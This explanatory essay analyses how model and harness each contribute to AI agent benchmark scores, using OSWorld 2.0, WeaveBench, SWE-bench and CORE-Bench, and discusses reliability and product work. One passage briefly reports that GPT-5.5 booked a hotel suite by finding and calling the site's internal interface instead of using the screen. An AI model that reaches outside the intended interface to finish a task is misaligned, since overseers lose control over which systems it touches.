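Yutori's Navigator n2 is a clearer case. It has 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small for a leading system. To train it, Yutori first had agents explore real applications to find out which tasks were possible. It then created a grader for each task and had more agents attempt the tasks, to find graders that accepted bad work or rejected good work. After each round of training, Yutori studied the new model's failures and created more tasks to address them. In two months it produced more than 10,000 tasks across hundreds of applications.

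Yutori reports that n2 scored 65.2% on OSWorld 2.0 at $1.46 per task. The company's chart labels this a partial score, not a completion rate, which Yutori doesn't report. Two models with partial scores of 62% to 63% on the official leaderboard completed about 27% of the tasks, so n2 may complete somewhat more than a quarter. Its score also depends on allowing it many steps. With only 150 steps, its partial score was 45.5%, according to Yutori's leaderboard.

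Even so, n2 costs far less to run. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 earned a partial score of 54.8% at about $72 per task, roughly 50 times n2's cost. On MyPCBench, which uses an invented user's accounts, n2 scored 82.6% and Opus 4.8 scored 62.0%.

These results don't show that n2 is more intelligent than Opus 4.8, because all five benchmarks on Yutori's page involve operating a computer, the skill that Yutori trained. A test of intelligence would need unfamiliar problems, such as software unlike anything in the training tasks or a harness the model had never used. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study in which models trained on runs from one harness lost as much as 29 points in another, while the same models without that training varied far less. This may not matter to a customer whose work resembles the training tasks, but it matters to someone comparing models.

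### Crossing two models with two harnesses

Developers often release a new model and a new harness together. To find out what each contributed, testers need to run both models in both harnesses, on the same tasks and with the same grader. These completion rates are invented:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 40% |
| New model | 45% | 70% |

The total gain is 40 points. The new harness adds 10 points to the old model but 25 to the new one, perhaps because only the new model can make good use of a tool for running code. The new model likewise adds 15 points in the old harness and 30 in the new one. The extra gain from having both is the interaction:

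interaction = (70 − 45) − (40 − 30) = 15 points

Neither change alone produces these 15 points. The harness seems to contribute 10 points and the model 30 if the developer upgrades the harness first, but 25 and 15 if the model is upgraded first. Averaging the two orders gives 17.5 points for the harness and 22.5 for the model, but this is only a convention for dividing up the interaction. An accurate report would give all four scores.

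An interaction is also hard to measure because it combines the uncertainty of four scores. With 100 tasks and independent runs, its standard error in this example would be about 9.5 points, so even a 15-point interaction could be due to chance. Running each combination several times would help. *MedicalHarness* (2026) divides the variation in scores into parts for the model, the harness, their interaction and differences between repeated runs. The last two can't be separated without repeated runs.

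### When the pairing matters most

WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that mix clicking with typed commands, provides a striking real example. *LongHorizon-Harness* reproduces the benchmark's official completion rates for two models in the harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI make:

| | Claude Code (Anthropic) | Codex CLI (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.9% | 35.1% |

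Each model is far ahead in its own company's harness, so anyone who compared them only in Claude Code would conclude that Anthropic had a much better model. The models differ by only about two points when averaged over both harnesses, and the harnesses differ by about four when averaged over both models. By the decomposition in *MedicalHarness*, the interaction between model and harness accounts for about 97% of the variation in this table, although that figure includes any chance differences between runs. In a third harness, OpenClaw, the models scored 35.1% and 33.3%.

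*When Agents Fail* (2026) also found that a change of harness can reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark.

### A new harness around the same model

LongHorizon-Harness, from a group at Alibaba, changes how an agent organizes long tasks. It uses the same model in three roles. A manager keeps a list of requirements and chooses the next piece of work, but can't operate the computer. An executor does that piece in a fresh session. An auditor then inspects the result, but isn't allowed to change anything relevant to the task. For order 1042, the auditor would open all three orders again, regardless of what the executor had reported.

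On OSWorld 2.0, this raised the number of tasks that Qwen 3.7-Plus completed from 3 of 108 to 9, and its partial score from 21.5% to 35.2%. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 7 completed tasks to 12 on a subset of 34, and its partial score rose from 55.8% to 66.9%. (The report's summary gives Opus's completion rates as 20.0% and 34.3%, which fit the same 7 and 12 tasks out of 35.)

These gains come from extra tools and extra computation as well as a better way of organizing the work. The official runs used for comparison took one action at a time through the screen. The new harness could also give work to an executor with a command line, and it let Qwen produce 3.6 times as much output.

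WeaveBench offers a fairer comparison, because Qwen worked inside Claude Code with the same privileges on the computer both times. Adding the manager and auditor raised Qwen's completion rate from 51.8% to 80.7%, but used 2.3 times as many tokens. Organizing the work differently also seems to help on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, where the success rate rose from 69.7% to 77.2% with 24% fewer tokens.

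In one task, for example, Qwen had to standardize the headings in a document using the word processor's own styles. With Claude Code alone, it edited the underlying file, stopped when the headings looked right, and scored zero. In LongHorizon-Harness, it applied the styles through the program, the auditor confirmed that all 15 headings had the required style, and the run scored 0.89.

The group also crossed two models with two harnesses on WeaveBench's 17 game tasks, with average scores between 0 and 1:

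| | Claude Code | LongHorizon-Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.680 | 0.809 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 0.524 | 0.733 |

The new harness raised the score of the weaker model, Qwen, by 0.209 and that of Opus by 0.129. Qwen in the new harness beat Opus in the old one. Based on the scores for single tasks, each gain is about 2.8 standard errors, so the harness very probably helped both models. But the difference between the gains is 0.08, with a standard error of 0.09, so the tasks don't show which model benefited more.

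The new harness's effect on token use clearly depended on the model. Opus used a third fewer tokens, while Qwen used about three times as many. A plausible explanation is that Opus, the stronger model, usually finished a piece of work on the first attempt, and Qwen had to keep repairing it.

OpenAI credits its 1.9-fold speed-up on Mind2Web to both Astra and an updated harness, and their contributions are harder to separate. Speed-ups multiply, so the figure could come from a harness 1.3 times as fast and a model 1.46 times as fast, or the reverse. OpenAI would have to publish the time for the old model in the new harness, or for Astra in the old one, to show how much each contributed.

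### Coding agents in many harnesses

Tests of coding agents suggest that changing the harness often makes little difference to the success rate. Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, and repeated runs without changing anything. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the typical comparison, the same share as running the same harness again.

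One of the three harnesses, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a single tool for typed commands and has no system for managing its history. Claude Code has many more tools and long instructions. Yet the two harnesses' average scores across the four models tested on the larger set of tasks differed by only 0.2 points (90% interval −0.9 to 1.2).

There were exceptions. The third harness, OpenCode, scored 8 to 9 points lower than the others with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it didn't continue replies that the output limit had cut off. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. Costs varied even when success rates did not. For some models, the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but for another it cost three to four times as much.

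*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared eight models and four harnesses across many benchmarks and estimated that the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harness. This ratio depends on which models and harnesses were compared, since adding one very weak model would increase it. The calculation also assumed that each harness helps every model equally, which the WeaveBench table contradicts.

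A harness can still greatly lower a model's score. CORE-Bench Hard tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42.2% in the benchmark's own harness, according to the leaderboard page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. In Claude Code it scored 77.8% at about half the cost, according to the page *Claude Code*. These percentages are consistent with 19 and 35 tasks out of 45, a gap too large to attribute to chance. According to *CORE-Bench Hard*, the maintainers also corrected a few grading errors and then declared the benchmark solved.

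But METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that Claude Code gave the same model no advantage. It estimated the length of the tasks that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 could complete, and neither Claude Code nor Codex did better than METR's own simple harnesses. The likeliest reason for the different results is that METR's harnesses were already good enough, since polishing a decent harness may add nothing even though fixing a poor one can add a great deal.

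### A stronger model that adds little to everyday work

A model can also be more intelligent without being much more useful for everyday work. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, will not be noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 as the default and Fable 5.2 for the hardest technical projects. Mowshowitz still prefers Opus 5.5 for editing.

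The benchmarks show a similar split. Fable 5.2 made a large gain on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of freelance projects, but Opus 5.5 kept a small lead on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, where a judge evaluates finished documents and other work.

One would expect this if everyday tasks are already easy for both models. Raising the success rate on a ten-minute task from 98% to 99% saves an average of six seconds of work, while raising it from 20% to 50% on a ten-hour project saves an average of three hours. A person who never delegates ten-hour projects gets almost no benefit from the stronger model, and may have to wait longer and pay more.

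In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) gave the model much harder work. From one request, and with no public instructions to follow, it turned a small programmable keyboard into a game console and wrote six games for it. It also rebuilt a famously demanding 1941 literature course as a website, which Mollick thinks would have taken people months.

Fable's first version of the course was accurate but joyless, and the next was a childish game. Each correction took minutes, but Mollick had to find the problems himself. For work like this, the time the user spends checking and judging the output matters more than whether the model can do the task at all. Both reviews are one person's impressions of a new model, so they are better evidence that such cases exist than of how common they are.

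### Is product work a separate and slower task?

In *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued that developers had badly underestimated the gap between an impressive demo and a reliable product. They named five obstacles: cost, reliability, privacy, safety and security, and the user interface.

Reliability is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They regard it as "somewhat orthogonal" to capability, meaning that one can improve without the other. People accept an ad-targeting system that is often wrong, as long as it beats the previous one, but they expect a travel agent to book the right destination every time. The methods that produce 90% success are unlikely to produce 100%. Some obstacles are social. An assistant needs access to private data, for example, and after a public outcry Microsoft retreated from a feature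 that recorded users' screens every few seconds. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected large economic effects to take a decade or more.

In a later post, *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan expect the step from 90% to 99% reliability to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%. The chance of completing all ten of ten unsupervised tasks correctly would rise from 35% to 90% with the first step and to 99% with the second. They think high-stakes autonomous work needs 99.9% to 99.999% reliability, and doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it.

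The opposing view is that stronger models will take over the work of the harness. It draws on Richard Sutton's 2019 "bitter lesson", which holds that general methods that use more computation tend to overtake methods built on designers' knowledge of a particular problem. Mowshowitz quotes Alex Albert of Anthropic predicting that "robotics will fall to the bitter lesson too". On a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 did better than most systems built specifically to control robots.

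In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argued that agents can learn to handle unusual cases, but often only by doing real tasks inside real organizations, which limits the speed of progress. Ajeya Cotra asked him what would happen if models became better at transferring skills from areas where training data is easy to collect. An agent might then book travel well without much practice at it.

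### What the evidence from 2026 supports

Some functions have moved from the harness into the model. Yutori trained n2 to choose between the screen and code, and to compress its own history, which harnesses used to do. Liu and Han's result for mini-SWE-agent also fits this view, since strong models did about as well with one tool as with a full product. They cite another study in which 35 successive releases of one harness did not significantly improve results with a fixed model but nearly doubled token use.

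OpenAI's safety test shows the same pattern. Astra did better without the Auto-review safeguard than GPT-5.6 Sol did with it. Astra made most of the safeguard's work on this test unnecessary, though an outside check is still useful against the remaining failures.

Clicking may be another example. In July, Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) called larger models and more tokens a dead end for computer use. It pointed out that the best model completed only 20.6% of OSWorld 2.0, and that agents often avoided the screen. GPT-5.5, for instance, booked a hotel suite by finding the website's internal interface and sending the reservation there. Steelman Labs sells an alternative in which a separate system handles the clicking. Within months, larger general models had roughly doubled the completion rate on OSWorld 2.0, and by December several lost no points to clicking or typing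 errors on short office tasks.

The case for product work is stronger on long tasks. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks. Models with higher average scores varied less from harness to harness, which fits the opposing view. But the share of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model, completed in full still varied by 9.1 points. Some of that variation is luck, because each combination ran only once. If seven equally good harnesses each had a standard error of 2 points, the best and worst would differ by about 5.4 points on average.

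Yao and colleagues also used some of the tasks to choose the best harness for each model, then tested those choices on the rest. Compared with using one harness for all models, this barely changed the average score but raised the rate of full completion by about 2.6 points. The benefit is small, but users don't have to finish the work themselves when a task is fully completed.

On OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic's best completion rate roughly doubled between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1, a larger gain than LongHorizon-Harness or StateAct achieved with a fixed Claude model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) therefore overstates the harness's importance when it calls the harness "the binding constraint" on long tasks.

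Simular's agent Sai shows that product work can improve results, but also that the gains are easy to overrate. Sai combines several existing models, and Simular reports that it scored 73% with partial credit, beating Claude Opus 5 at about two thirds of the cost. However, Sai fully completed fewer tasks than Opus 5 did in either of Opus 5's two leaderboard results.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that reliability needs separate work has mixed support. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models broke fewer rules and were better calibrated, while consistency improved little. *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, the study's website, presents this as evidence that developers can improve reliability when they aim for it. General progress in training could also have caused the improvement. The study predates the strongest current models, so it can't show whether they are more consistent.

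Their forecast that progress on all five obstacles would be slow looks wrong for cost. They had already noted that the price of a given level of ability fell more than a hundredfold in 18 months, and n2's price is further evidence of how fast it can fall. But greater intelligence does less to solve privacy and access. More people may connect their email and bank accounts to a more intelligent model, but the model can't give itself permission, and shouldn't, and it can't make a company change who approves an expense claim. Stronger models are therefore likely to replace the parts of a product that compensate for a model's weaknesses much sooner than the parts that give it access or keep it accountable.

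### Can one score track both?

The obvious candidate is the capabilities index from Epoch AI. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that converts a model's position on the index's scale into an expected score. A curve of this kind has the form

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *d*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is the steepness of the curve. If *a* = 1, a model one point above the benchmark's difficulty scores 73%, compared with 50% for a model exactly at it. The same one-point improvement raises a model that is already four points above from 98.2% to only 99.3%.

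The curve helps explain why usefulness often, but not always, rises with capability. A more capable model greatly benefits people whose tasks are near the limit of what models can do, while people with easy tasks hardly notice the difference, as with Fable 5.2. A capability index is therefore a reasonable first guide to which model to try on difficult work.

A scale of model intelligence can't track usefulness in general, because it gives a model the same position whatever product the model is in. Astra's position is the same at either speed and price, and with or without access to the customer's shop account. The time that users save would reflect all of these differences, but you couldn't tell from an increase whether the model, the harness or the price had changed.

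A developer who wants to measure both the model's intelligence and the product's usefulness has to test the model on unfamiliar problems in a fixed harness and the product on the work its customers actually delegate. When a new model and a new harness are ready at the same time, the developer also needs to test the new model in the old harness and the old model in the new one while the old versions are still available.
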